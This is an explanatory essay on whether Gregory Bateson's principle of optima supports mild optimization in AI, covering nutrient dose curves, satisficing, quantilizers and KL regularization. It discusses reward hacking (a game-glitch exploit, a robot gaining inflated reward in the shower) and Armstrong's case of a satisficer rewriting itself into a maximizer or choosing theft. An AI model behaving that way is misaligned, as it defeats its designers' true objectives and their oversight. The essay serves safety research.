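# Bateson's Principle of Optima as an Argument for Mild Optimization in AI

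## The argument and its terms

In *Mind and Nature* (1979), Gregory Bateson claimed that biology has no monotone values, where more of something is always better or always worse. He thought that everything an organism needs, such as calcium in the diet or conflict in a relationship, has an optimal level. Below that level the organism has too little, and above it the thing becomes toxic. He made a possible exception for money.

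Bateson (1904–1980), the son of the geneticist William Bateson, trained as an anthropologist and did fieldwork in New Guinea and, with Margaret Mead, in Bali. He later studied schizophrenia and dolphins. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) places him in the founding circle of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

AI developers face a problem that looks related. They train a system to raise a score, and if it does so by every available means, it may do things they never wanted. Mild optimization refers to any design that pursues an objective without trying to maximize it. Bateson's principle seems to favour such designs, but whether it does depends on how one interprets the principle and on whether a trained machine is enough like an organism for it to apply.

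### Where "mild optimization" came from

The phrase "mild optimization" entered AI safety in the summer of 2016. On 27 July, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a post, *New paper* (2016), announcing a research agenda that would take up about half of the team's time. The agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed mild optimization as the seventh of eight research topics.

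The argument starts from the difficulty of telling a capable machine what one wants. Suppose a team asks an AI system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search widely through possible remedies, but disapprove of one to fill the world with robotic laboratories that run fast experiments and wreck the biosphere. People see the difference at once, but naive attempts to write it into an objective usually reward something nobody intended.

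Taylor and colleagues use several examples to illustrate why changing the objective does not obviously help. A system told to make paperclips uses every resource it can reach to make as many as physics allows. Told to make only a thousand, it uses every resource to be certain that it has made a thousand and that its sensors are not faulty. If a penalty for side effects is added, it may work just as ingeniously to keep bystanders from noticing what it does. Because the system's effort is unlimited in each case, they propose limiting the effort itself, so that a system reaches its goals "pretty well, with pretty high probability", using plans that are clever but not as clever as possible.

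In their agenda, Taylor and colleagues noted that many AI systems of 2016 were already mild optimizers simply because they were weak. That kind of safety decreases as systems improve. Engineers also had a few ad hoc methods. They stopped training early, before a model began to fit noise in its training data, and they limited how many moves ahead a computer chess player could look, because "challenge the human player, but not too much" is a hard goal to specify. But they had no general method. Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to penalize excessive optimization itself, and thought it was unclear how to measure it.

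### The argument in four steps

Bateson does not appear in that statement of the problem, which draws on computer science and on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An argument from his principle to mild optimization would run as follows:

1. The things that are good for a living system have optima.
2. Pushing one variable past its optimum harms the whole system.
3. AI training pushes one score.
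4. So developers should limit how hard AI systems optimize.

Steps 1 and 2 are Bateson's. He reached the first thirty years before *Mind and Nature*, in a 1949 essay on Bali reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson 1972). The essay compares human societies with the games of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose players care about a single scale of value, such as money. Bateson objected that mammals have many values that cannot substitute for one another, and that an animal has to keep its supply of each within tolerable limits rather than try to maximize any of them.

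For step 2, Bateson relied on W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist. Ashby had argued that a complex system of interacting parts lasts only if something prevents any variable from being maximized, since a continued increase in one ends in irreversible change. In an essay written for a 1970 conference on city planning, Bateson explained that every variable has an upper and a lower limit of tolerance. When stress holds one variable close to its limit, the variables linked to it can no longer move freely, because moving them would push the first one past its limit. The rigidity spreads until the system has little room left to adapt. Bateson thought this process was most certain to end in extinction when people choose their actions "in order to maximize single variables".

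Step 3 is roughly true, but its description of a single variable under pressure fits the training run better than it fits everything a developer does. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on fifteen years of building prediction systems for governments. They observe that the training algorithm optimizes one number, while the whole product around it (the choice of data, the staff who act on the predictions, the retraining schedule) has to serve several aims at once.

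The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4. A training score is not a nutrient, and Bateson's biology doesn't establish what happens when a score rises. Connecting the steps requires another premise, and the most promising one concerns what the score leaves out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Taylor and colleagues quote, pointed out that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables in its world will often drive the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad. This suggests a link to Bateson, because the neglected variables may well include things with optima, such as room temperature or working hours, and an extreme value of either is harmful in the way Bateson described.

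But the premise also changes the source of the harm. Too much calcium is itself toxic, whereas in Russell's case the score could rise forever without hurting anyone, and the harm is to things that nobody specified. This second mechanism does not depend on biology. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on AI optimization on the grounds that any learning process makes errors and that stating a developer's intent perfectly is impossible in practice. If that argument holds, Bateson's principle is not needed to reach step 4, though it could still add a reason to expect that the things a score omits have upper as well as lower limits.

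Two recent works come near the combined argument without quite making it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, contrasts Ashby's idea of a goal, which is to keep many connected variables within desirable limits, with the one-dimensional objective of a standard AI agent. But Heylighen holds that language models have no goals of their own, and that the real task is to get them to apply the human values they have learned from text. De Unánue and Sobrino recommend settling for good enough and count Bateson among the cyberneticians they admire, but their reason is that a model in use changes the system it predicts, so the best solution today may not be the best one after the model has acted on that system.

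### Proxies and ways of holding back

A school wants its pupils to understand mathematics. Understanding is its true objective, meaning everything the designers of a system want, including what they failed to write down. The school cannot measure understanding directly, so it sets an exam and uses the mark as a proxy, a measurable score that takes the place of the true objective.

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Heylighen gives the example of teaching to the test. At first, teaching for the exam also teaches mathematics. Later the teachers drill old questions, and marks keep rising while understanding falls. AI researchers call this stage over-optimization. They use the term reward hacking when an AI system scores well on the proxy through behaviour that scores badly on the true objective. For instance, a program that learns to play a video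 game for points may find a glitch that yields huge scores and stop playing the game as its programmers intended. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because they get better at finding glitches.

Over-optimization probably explains much of the appeal of Bateson's principle to people who work on AI. As more effort goes into raising pupils' marks, their understanding rises, peaks and then falls, much as the benefit of calcium does with increasing intake. But more understanding would still be better, whereas too much calcium is toxic. Understanding peaks because the marks increasingly diverge from what they were meant to measure.

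Three methods of holding a system back recur in the literature. The oldest is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. Bateson described an example from Bali, though he did not use the word. When a village sold an animal from its herd, it could not accept less than it had paid, and Bateson noted that this rule set a minimum price and did not require anyone to maximize the treasury.

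The other two methods need a base policy (or base distribution), a reference behaviour that the system must stay close to. This might be how people perform the task, or how an AI model behaved before its developers trained it on a reward.

A quantilizer ranks the options by the proxy and then picks at random from the top fraction, with each option weighted by how common it is in the base distribution. The visitor could list the meals that residents ate last month, rank them by the restaurants' online ratings, and choose one at random from the best tenth. A restaurant with perfect but fake ratings and no customers would never be chosen. Taylor invented the method, and MIRI's *New paper* on quantilizers describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It illustrates the danger with a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective gives no weight to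 causing a crash. Human traders seldom do things that would crash a market, so a quantilizer that starts from their behaviour seldom does either. Taylor also proved a bound on a quantilizer's expected harm.

KL-regularized optimization maximizes the proxy minus a penalty on the system's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy. KL divergence measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from that policy, and it gives most weight to things that the system now does often and the base policy would hardly ever have done. Imagine a new magazine editor whose pay rises with sales but who loses money for each article that the old magazine would have been unlikely to print, with larger losses for less likely articles. She will change the magazine where the extra sales earn her more than she loses. A big enough jump in sales could lead her to print almost anything, whereas the visitor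 who picks from the best tenth must stay within that tenth, whatever the gain from leaving it. Both methods measure or restrict departure from a reference, rather than measuring optimization itself, which Taylor and colleagues did not know how to do.

### Three readings of the conclusion

"Developers should limit how hard AI systems optimize" can mean at least three things:

- (a) The objective itself should have a peak, so that too much counts against the system as well as too little.
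- (b) The objective may reward more without end, but the search for a high score should stop early.
- (c) Nature's record is a reason to expect that limited systems are safer, whatever form the limit takes.

Keeping a variable near an optimum is easy to confuse with mild optimization, because both sound like moderation. Bateson used the house thermostat as an example of a self-correcting circuit, in which a rise in one quantity sets off a change that brings it down again. In a house with both heating and cooling, a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the cooling at 23 degrees and the heating at 17. Biologists call this homeostasis, the keeping of a variable near a target level by correcting deviations in both directions. A quantilizer trading stocks is mild only in how selectively it searches for plans. It has no target level of profit, so it ranks a plan that earns two million above one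 that earns one million, and a plan that earns three million above both.

An objective with a peak and a gentle search can each exist without the other. A system that must make exactly a thousand paperclips has an objective with a peak, since one more would be an error, but it may still use every resource it can reach to make sure of the count. A stock-market quantilizer searches gently, but for something it can never have too much of. Satisficing falls awkwardly between the two, because its threshold defines when an option is good enough, but an extreme option can also pass it.

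Bateson's principle bears most directly on (a), because it concerns the shape of a value, not how hard anyone pursues it. He wrote less that bears on (b). The closest is probably his description of Balinese households, most of which saved with "a limited level of aspiration" until they had enough for a ceremony and then spent the money. But in the same essay he imagined an umpire who protects a group of competing players from ruin, and he described the umpire's task as an attempt to maximize the chances against the maximization of any single variable. He evidently saw no contradiction in pursuing balance as hard as one can. Someone who accepts that every good has an optimum can therefore still build a system that searches for the optimum without restraint.

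Reading (c) is an inference from a track record, so its strength depends on how good the record is and how closely AI systems resemble the organisms in it. Bateson made one inference of this general kind himself, in the 1970 essay. He remarked that animals eat from appetite, habit and social convention more than from hunger, so no single failure stops them eating, while engineers build things to meet a need directly and get less viable products. He thought planners should take note. But his lesson was about having several causes for one vital act, not about optima. Assessing the claim about optima requires examining the biological record, beginning with whether living things are as free of monotone values as he believed.

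## Evidence from living systems

Bateson's case for optima takes up about a page of *Mind and Nature* and relies on examples rather than measurements. Besides calcium and conflict, Bateson lists food, warmth, sex and entertainment among the things that have a best amount. Too much oxygen is toxic, and people can have too much psychotherapy.

Bateson made money the exception because people suppose that more of it is always better, so that $1,001 is better than $1,000. But he suspected that this holds only for money considered by itself, and that money too may become toxic through its effects on its owners. He called the belief "antibiological", but said that living things can learn it. His essay on Bali suggests how. He argued there that when people see a situation as competitive, their many values shrink to one or two simple scales, such as money or prestige.

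Nick Humphrey, who worked on animal behaviour at Cambridge, reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1979 and warned readers to distrust its science. He also accused Bateson of committing a fallacy by concluding that evolution is a mental process because the two share certain properties. Bateson replied that he was proud to reason this way, and gave the example "men die, grass dies, so men are grass". He thought that metaphor and much of science depend on such inferences, though he admitted that they lack the force of a deduction. Their dispute was about mind rather than optima, but applying a lesson from organisms to AI systems requires the same kind of inference, so the claim about optima needs better support than Bateson's word.

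### The double-sized horse

Bateson used a fable to explain why more of a good thing can do harm. A geneticist named P. U. Posif wins a Nobel Prize for creating a horse twice as long, high and thick as an ordinary Clydesdale, a heavy draught horse. It weighs eight times as much, and a crane has to lift it to its feet every morning. Its skin has only four times the normal area and is twice as thick, so the horse overheats unless someone keeps hoses running over it. It pants constantly because its windpipe has only four times the normal cross-section but has to supply eight times the body.

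If any animal grows by a factor of k in every direction, its areas grow by k² and its volume by k³. The load on each square centimetre of bone, skin or windpipe therefore grows by k³/k², which is k, so doubling the horse's dimensions doubles the load. Bateson attributed such trouble to linked variables growing at different rates, and said it may come suddenly. Traffic, for example, can increase for years without visible effect until the roads jam.

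The fable is less informative about where an optimum lies, because the rest of the design can move it. Bateson compared the harbour porpoise with a whale ten times as long, which has a thousand times the volume, only a hundred times the surface, and blubber nearly a foot thick. The reasoning applied to the horse implies that the whale should overheat. He called its heat budget mysterious and supposed that it sheds heat by moving blood through its fins and tail flukes. Some organisms also keep growing past a safe size. A coconut palm grows taller all its life while its trunk hardly thickens, and it normally dies by falling over.

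### How two curves make a peak

Nutrients usually follow a simpler pattern than horses. The first units of a nutrient do the most good, because they relieve a shortage, and later units do less. Meanwhile the harm from a surplus starts small and accelerates. Suppose that a dose x runs from 0 to 10, that its benefit is 10x − x²/2, and that its harm is x²/2. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives the net value:

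V(x) = 10x − x²

| Dose x | Benefit | Harm | Net value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 6 | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| 8 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The fifth unit is worth having because it adds 5.5 of benefit and only 4.5 of harm. These figures are reversed for the sixth unit, which therefore lowers V. Benefit rises at the rate 10 − x and harm at the rate x, so V reaches its peak of 25 where the two rates are equal, at x = 5. At x = 10, the benefit is larger than at any lower dose, but the harm is equally large, so V is zero.

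A benefit that levels off does not produce a peak by itself. Without the harm, the curve would climb to 50 and flatten there, and a large dose would at worst be partly wasted. *Nutrient–response modeling with a single and interpretable artificial neuron* treats this kind of curve, which rises and levels off without falling, as typical of essential nutrients. Bertrand's rule, by contrast, states that surpluses of key nutrients also reduce an animal's performance. *Nutrient Balancing by a Wild Browsing Herbivore*, a work on snowshoe hares, attributes the reduction to the burden of getting rid of the excess.

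### Measured curves

Feeding trials can show whether a response peaks or plateaus if the doses go high enough. In *Calcium requirements for Japanese quail in the early growth period*, Ahmadi, Shojaeian and colleagues (2025) divided 450 quail chicks among five diets with different amounts of calcium and fed them from the 11th to the 24th day after hatching.

| Calcium in the feed (%) | Weight gain (g) | Feed eaten per gram gained (g) |
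|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.80 | 3.82 |
| 0.70 | 7.13 | 3.77 |
| 0.80 | 7.27 | 3.58 |
| 0.90 | 6.27 | 4.21 |
| 1.00 | 6.00 | 4.34 |

The chicks ate about the same amount on every diet but turned less of it into weight when the feed held more than 0.80% calcium. This fall is easier to trust than the rise before it, because weight gain drops by 1.27 grams between 0.80% and 1.00%, more than five times the standard error of a group's average, while the rise from 0.60% to 0.80% is only about twice that error. Unlike V, the curve is lopsided, rising gently and falling steeply. Ahmadi and colleagues put the peak for growth at 0.788%, but their method assumes a peak and only estimates its position, because it fits lines that rise to a break point and then fall.

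An earlier trial at the same university found a different pattern. In *Calcium requirements in growing Japanese quail from 21 to 35 days post-hatch*, Pourmollaei, Ghazaghi and colleagues (2024) reported that older birds gained between 7.91 and 8.17 grams a day on diets with 0.45% to 0.90% calcium, but 7.09 grams at 1.05%. Growth seems to plateau and then drop, so a researcher who had stopped at 0.90% would have seen no harm.

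In carp, selenium produced a curve closer to the textbook parabola. *Effects of Short-Term Dietary Sodium Selenite Supplementation on Antioxidant Status* reports that fish without a supplement gained 42.3% in weight over eight weeks, those given 1 milligram per kilogram of feed gained 53.9%, and those given 2 milligrams gained 50.0%. The fitted curve, −8.501x² + 30.672x + 26.915, peaks at x = 1.804. (The x apparently counts selenium already in the basic feed, since the equation gives only 26.9% at x = 0.) Traits other than growth also show peaks. *Nutritional quality modulates trait variability* describes an experiment on many traits in one species, including some that presumably make no difference to survival. Every trait peaked at some quality of diet, though some peaks were much sharper than others.

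The human evidence is weaker, partly because researchers can't give people toxic doses to find the point at which more becomes harmful. *Dietary calcium intake and mortality risk from cardiovascular disease and all causes* pooled studies that followed people over time and found a higher risk of death among those who took in less than about 900 milligrams a day. Above that level, the risk stopped falling but didn't clearly rise. The studies were observational, so people who took in little calcium may have differed in other ways.

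The evidence that vitamin D has an optimal dose for preventing falls is mixed. *Vitamin D Sources, Metabolism, and Deficiency* describes a year-long randomized trial that gave older women a placebo or one of seven daily doses. Only women on the three middle doses, from 1,600 to 3,200 international units, had fewer falls than those on placebo. But *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for vitamin D* compares several trials with doses of 4,000 units or more and finds only a slight increase in the risk of falling, too small to rule out chance. In one of those trials, people on 4,000 units did worse than people on 10,000, which is hard to explain if high doses cause falls.

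Bateson was therefore roughly right about nutrients. The benefit of most nutrients eventually peaks and then declines as the dose rises, although the peak can span a wide range of doses over which more makes no difference.

### Essential variables

Homeostasis keeps an animal's internal conditions steady without outside adjustment. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby, on whom Bateson relied, called the conditions it protects "essential variables". These are closely tied to survival and to each other, so a large change in one soon brings large changes in the rest. A man soon dies if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has no further effect. Ashby could then define survival without reference to purpose: an animal survives as long as none of its essential variables goes outside its limits.

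Ashby's first example was blood sugar, which should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. When it falls below about 0.07%, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal also gets hungry. When it rises too high, the pancreas releases more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood. Above 0.18%, the kidneys also pass some into the urine. This is feedback, as in the thermostat, and Ashby thought that learned behaviour follows the same pattern. A kitten may walk straight into a fire or sit too far away and stay cold, while an experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up.

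The quail trials show how homeostasis and the dose curve, which concern different quantities, fit together. The calcium in Pourmollaei and colleagues' feed more than doubled from the lowest diet to the highest, but the calcium in the birds' blood stayed between 10.76 and 11.07 milligrams per decilitre, with no significant trend. The birds on the highest dose grew more slowly even though their blood calcium was normal. This would make sense if the work of keeping an essential variable normal, here by getting rid of surplus calcium, can itself do damage.

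However, two-sided limits apply only to things that a body needs. Ashby remarked that a chimney keeps the smoke in a room near its optimum, "which is zero". Food regulators make a similar distinction. *Statement on the derivation of Health‐Based Guidance Values (HBGVs) for regulated products* explains that the usual method for additives and pesticides, which sets only an upper limit, does not suit essential trace elements, because too little of these is also harmful. For these elements, experts look for an acceptable range with both a lower and an upper limit. If Bateson meant that nothing in biology is always worse in larger amounts, smoke is a counterexample. His claim is easier to defend if it covers only things that organisms want.

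Bateson also thought that a variable which stays too long at a middle value loses its freedom to vary, because other variables expand into the space it does not use. He therefore did not recommend the middle at all times. He gave physical exercise as a remedy, since it keeps the body flexible by pushing many of its variables to extremes. In his account, such extremes are acceptable as long as the variables can return from them.

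### Purposes that cut the circuit

In two 1968 papers, Bateson explained how people destroy such arrangements. Bateson argued that people pursuing a conscious purpose reason in straight lines: D is desirable, B leads to C, and C leads to D, so they should do B. Living systems are made of loops, and someone looking for a way to D will notice only the part of the loop that leads there and miss the part that would have corrected the action.

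One of Bateson's examples is a diver who learns to ignore the urge to breathe. A build-up of carbon dioxide, which is fairly harmless, causes this urge long before the body runs dangerously short of oxygen. Ignoring it lets the diver stay down longer but removes the warning. Another example is the insecticide DDT, which Bateson discussed in testimony to a committee of the Hawaii senate in 1970. DDT met urgent needs for more food and less malaria. But it also killed the animals that kept the insects in check, while the insects became resistant. By then a large industry depended on selling more DDT. Bateson overstated the outcome when he said it was reasonably certain that all fish-eating birds were doomed. Many of them recovered after governments restricted DDT.

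Bateson worried most about organizations. Companies, unions, political parties and nations seemed to him "self-maximizing entities" made up of only parts of people. For example, when a Mr Smith enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only about the company's purposes and set aside the rest of his judgment.

These examples are the closest Bateson's writings come to the problem of a machine optimizing a narrow score. They illustrate the danger of missing information more than that of excessive effort. The diver gets into trouble because he has suppressed a signal, and diving less eagerly would delay the trouble but not prevent it. As remedies, Bateson recommended humility, art, love, religion and contact with animals, because he thought they let people perceive more of the system they belong to.

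### Does natural selection maximize?

In a review of *Mind and Nature*, Danny Yee offered seeds as a counterexample to Bateson's rule because, other things being equal, a plant that produces more of them does better. Bateson had conceded much of this himself in 1968, when he said that every species must be able to produce more young than there were parents, and that any species that cannot is doomed.

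Selection favours more surviving descendants without limit, and the number of descendants determines how many seeds are best for a plant. Seeds take sugar and minerals to make, so a plant that makes more of them must make them smaller or grow smaller roots, and at some point it will leave fewer surviving descendants. The reply that other things are never equal therefore shows that there is an optimum number of seeds, but not an optimum number of descendants.

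Bateson would probably have given an ecological reply. If someone kills the thrushes in a wood, some other population will grow exponentially until something stops it. If hunger stops it, the survivors will be half starved and their food supply may never recover. He concluded that a creature that wins against its environment destroys itself. That may well be true of a species over the long run, but a variant that leaves more offspring can still spread in the meantime, because future harm does not affect present selection.

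A better defence is that reproductive success is not good *for the organism* in the way calcium is. The century plant, which Bateson mentions a few pages after his claim about monotone values, lives for many years, flowers once and dies. Flowering continues its lineage but does not benefit the plant itself. Fitness is thus a monotone value for selection, and Bateson's rule holds if it covers only what organisms need and want. That rule is narrower than his heading, which denies that biology has any monotone values.

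Biologists explain optima by assuming that something is at a maximum. When no available food has the right mix of nutrients, an animal has to eat too much of one or too little of another. *Nutrigonometry IV* studies the rules that animals have evolved for this, and finds that migratory locusts follow one called closest distance optimization. Suppose a locust needs 10 units of protein and 10 of carbohydrate, but its only food has twice as much protein as carbohydrate. It gets closest to this target by eating 12 units of protein and 6 of carbohydrate. The locust has an optimum for each nutrient, but it also optimizes by getting as close to the target as its food allows.

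Ashby, whom Bateson cited against maximizing any variable, saw no conflict here either. In his *Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he wrote that eyes, roots and claws have their forms so as to "maximise the chance of survival", a passage quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems* (2019). The two ideas are consistent because the chance of survival is a score for the whole organism, not one of the interacting variables inside its body. An animal that maximizes its chance of keeping its blood sugar within limits, whatever happens next, will hold it well away from both.

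### A peak is a maximum of something

The same point applies to the nutrient curve. A farmer who knows V should feed exactly 5 units, where V reaches its maximum of 25. Bateson's principle is a reason not to maximize x, but it gives no reason to hold back from maximizing V, which has no optimum in his sense because a higher V is always better. Even Bateson wrote that the Balinese, instead of pursuing wealth or prestige, seem to maximize something like stability, though he warned that he was using the word metaphorically.

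This objection seems right, and it limits what biology can contribute to the case for mild optimization. It leaves open what someone should do who does not know V. The curve itself offers a little help, since it is nearly flat at the top. A dose of 4 or 6 still yields 24 of the possible 25, so a farmer who stops somewhat short of the best estimate loses almost nothing, while one who mistakes x for V and feeds 10 loses everything. (A quantilizer that ranked doses by size would lean towards the same mistake.)

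Each trial measures several outcomes, and these peak at different calcium levels. Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the best level for quail as 0.788% for growth, 0.835% for bone density and 0.852% for one measure of the immune response. These differences are small, but those in meat chickens are larger. *Dietary calcium requirements of broilers fed a conventional corn-soybean meal diet* describes seven diets, from 0.60% to 1.20% calcium, on which growth fell steadily as calcium rose, while bone strength and bone density rose and then fell. The birds' estimated requirements ranged from 0.80% to 1.00%. A producer who cared only about growth would choose the lowest level in the trial, 0.60%, and get heavier birds with poorer bones.

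Using growth as the score causes the damage here because growth leaves out the skeleton, and an optimum for calcium does not prevent that. Choosing a single dose requires deciding how many grams of meat a stronger bone is worth, which no feeding trial can settle. No trial has measured everything that matters to a chicken, so these trials cannot show whether maximizing an objective that left nothing out would be dangerous.

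## What can be proved about satisficing and quantilization

The designers of an AI system are usually like a farmer who can measure the dose but does not know V. They cannot prove how bad their proxy's omissions are, but they can prove what a method of choosing guarantees if the omissions stay within some limit. For quantilizers, the required limit is fairly modest. Satisficing has fewer proven guarantees, partly because Simon meant it to solve a different problem.

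### Simon's house seller

Economists in the 1950s assumed that a rational person assigns a value to every possible outcome, estimates its probability, and picks the action with the best result. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that anyone does this in a choice of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure, in which a person divides the outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and takes the first action they find whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. He called the dividing line the "aspiration level", a term from psychology, and used the word "satisfice" in a sequel a year later.

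Suppose someone selling a house considers any offer of at least $15,000 acceptable. Being as content with $16,000 as with $25,000 can be reasonable, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. Simon worked out the best acceptance price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing optimally from then on. Calculating it takes almost complete knowledge of the offers still to come. A seller who lacks this knowledge can start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust. Chess players simplify their choices in a similar way. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them if he looked only for a clearly winning position.

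Simon's reason for stopping a search early was that people lack the knowledge and computing power to continue. He did not question the payoff, since a higher price really is better for the seller. Designers who distrust an AI system's proxy have nearly the opposite worry, that the search will succeed too well. Faster computers weaken Simon's reason for stopping early and strengthen theirs.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that satisficing is more than a low-effort approximation to optimizing. A satisficer aims at a range of outcomes and behaves differently once it has reached that range. The paper's model agent explores rarely tried actions while nothing meets its target and sticks to a good action once it has found one. If the target is too high, the agent never stops exploring. A satisficer is therefore mild only when its target is within reach. Simon had allowed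 for this by letting aspirations fall when satisfactory options are hard to find.

Simon also considered choices involving several values with no common measure, such as a job's salary, climate, prestige and the work itself. He set a minimum for each value and counted a job as satisfactory if it met all of them. This resembles Bateson's account of mammals, which have to keep many values within tolerable limits. But Simon's rule sets only minimums, whereas anything with an optimum also needs a maximum.

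### What a threshold lets through

A threshold excludes options that score too low, but it doesn't exclude harmful options that score well. If a system has to raise a million dollars, running a successful business and emptying other people's bank accounts both meet the threshold. Simon's procedure takes the first option that does, so the result depends on the order of the search. Buyers determine that order for a house seller, and habit and law make most people consider theft only after many other options, if at all. The definition of satisficing doesn't specify a search order, so it doesn't prevent a machine from considering theft first.

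The exact form of the threshold also matters. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a satisficer that accepts any action with an expected yield of at least nine paperclips, such as a 90% chance of having made ten. A reader pointed out that it would also accept a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected yield is ten. Designers can rule out this gamble by capping each outcome's score at nine before averaging. But a system that maximizes the capped score may check its count forever, like the thousand-paperclip machine.

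Armstrong's main objection concerns systems that can modify themselves. If E stands for an expected value, then

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

because the maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected U and the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So if some plan would bring a satisficer up to its threshold, the satisficer could also get there by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the rest to its new self. When the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier route. Building a separate maximizer would work as well. Armstrong concluded that, without very careful rules against this, people should assume that satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers.

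Another reader, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer must become a maximizer to reach its threshold. Sally, whose threshold is nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it. An agent that chose its whole strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself, but only because it would already plan to refuse the nine.

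The example works because nine is the most that anyone can expect from this game. If Sally's threshold were 8.5, she would have no reason to change. More generally, Armstrong's inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. When a reader raised this point, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would itself satisfy the requirement, whereas remaining a satisficer might not. That seems right, but it makes self-modification one more option that the threshold permits without favouring, alongside emptying the bank accounts.

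Readers suggested two ways to exclude it. One was to give a system a score of 1 if its expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximizer would overshoot the range, so the system would have a reason not to become one. Armstrong regarded such a system as a maximizer with an unusual objective, and nothing in its design limits how hard it tries to hit the range. The other was to give a system many thresholds at once, since a plan that passes hundreds of separate tests is less likely to ruin something that nobody thought to test. This is plausible rather than proved, but it is close in spirit to Bateson's many values. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops designs that combine a target range with a further choice based on safety criteria.

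### Choosing at random above the threshold

Another fix keeps the threshold but changes how the system picks among the options that meet it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied an agent that moves between many states and sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a few states the reward signal is corrupt, so the agent may see a high reward where the true one is zero. Their example is a robot that sees an inflated reward whenever it stands in the shower. An agent that looks for the highest reward it can see may settle in a corrupt state where the true reward is zero.

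Their alternative visits every state, lists those whose visible reward reaches a threshold δ, picks one from the list at random and stays there. Suppose that at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states make the list. With δ = 0.968, the list contains at least 3.2% of all states. Even if it includes every corrupt state, these make up at most about 3.2% of it (0.1 divided by 3.2). The agent therefore has at least a 96.8% chance of ending up in a sound state, where the true reward is at least 0.968. Its average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. Under the same conditions, an agent that simply pursues reward can lose nearly everything.

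Randomness helps when the corrupt states are the ones that a maximizer would choose. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it would achieve nothing if those states were scattered at random. It also matters whether the agent randomizes over actions or over states. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state and a great many lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher visible reward. Standard methods of adding randomness to an agent's actions land it in the corrupt state almost every time, because so many actions lead there. Choosing at random between the two states gives it an even chance of reaching the good one.

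This agent is a satisficer with a rule for choosing among acceptable options. A random choice is safe only if bad options make up a small share of them. The proof meets this condition by assuming that good states are plentiful, while Taylor's quantilizer meets it by measuring how plentiful they are under a base distribution.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

The base distribution gives each action a a probability b(a). A quantilizer with fraction q takes actions in order of their score on the proxy U, best first, until their combined base probability reaches q, then picks one of them with probability proportional to b(a). With q = 1, it samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions with nonzero base probability.

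Now let c(a) be the unmeasured cost of an action, the amount by which the proxy overstates its true value, so that V = U − c. Taylor's guarantee takes two steps to derive:

1. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a combined base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each by q. An action that straddles the cut-off gets only the probability left over, and the rest get none. So no action has a probability above b(a)/q.
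2. If costs are never negative, multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives an expected cost of at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution.

A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base, and one that picks from the top hundredth has at most a hundred times. The designers need only an upper limit, k, on the average cost of ordinary behaviour, not knowledge of which actions are costly or why. The average true value of the quantilizer's choices is then at least their average proxy score minus k/q.

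*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this with picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick will probably be fine, so nobody has to inspect the apples. Someone who searches the heap for the best-looking apple may use a test that the rotten one passes.

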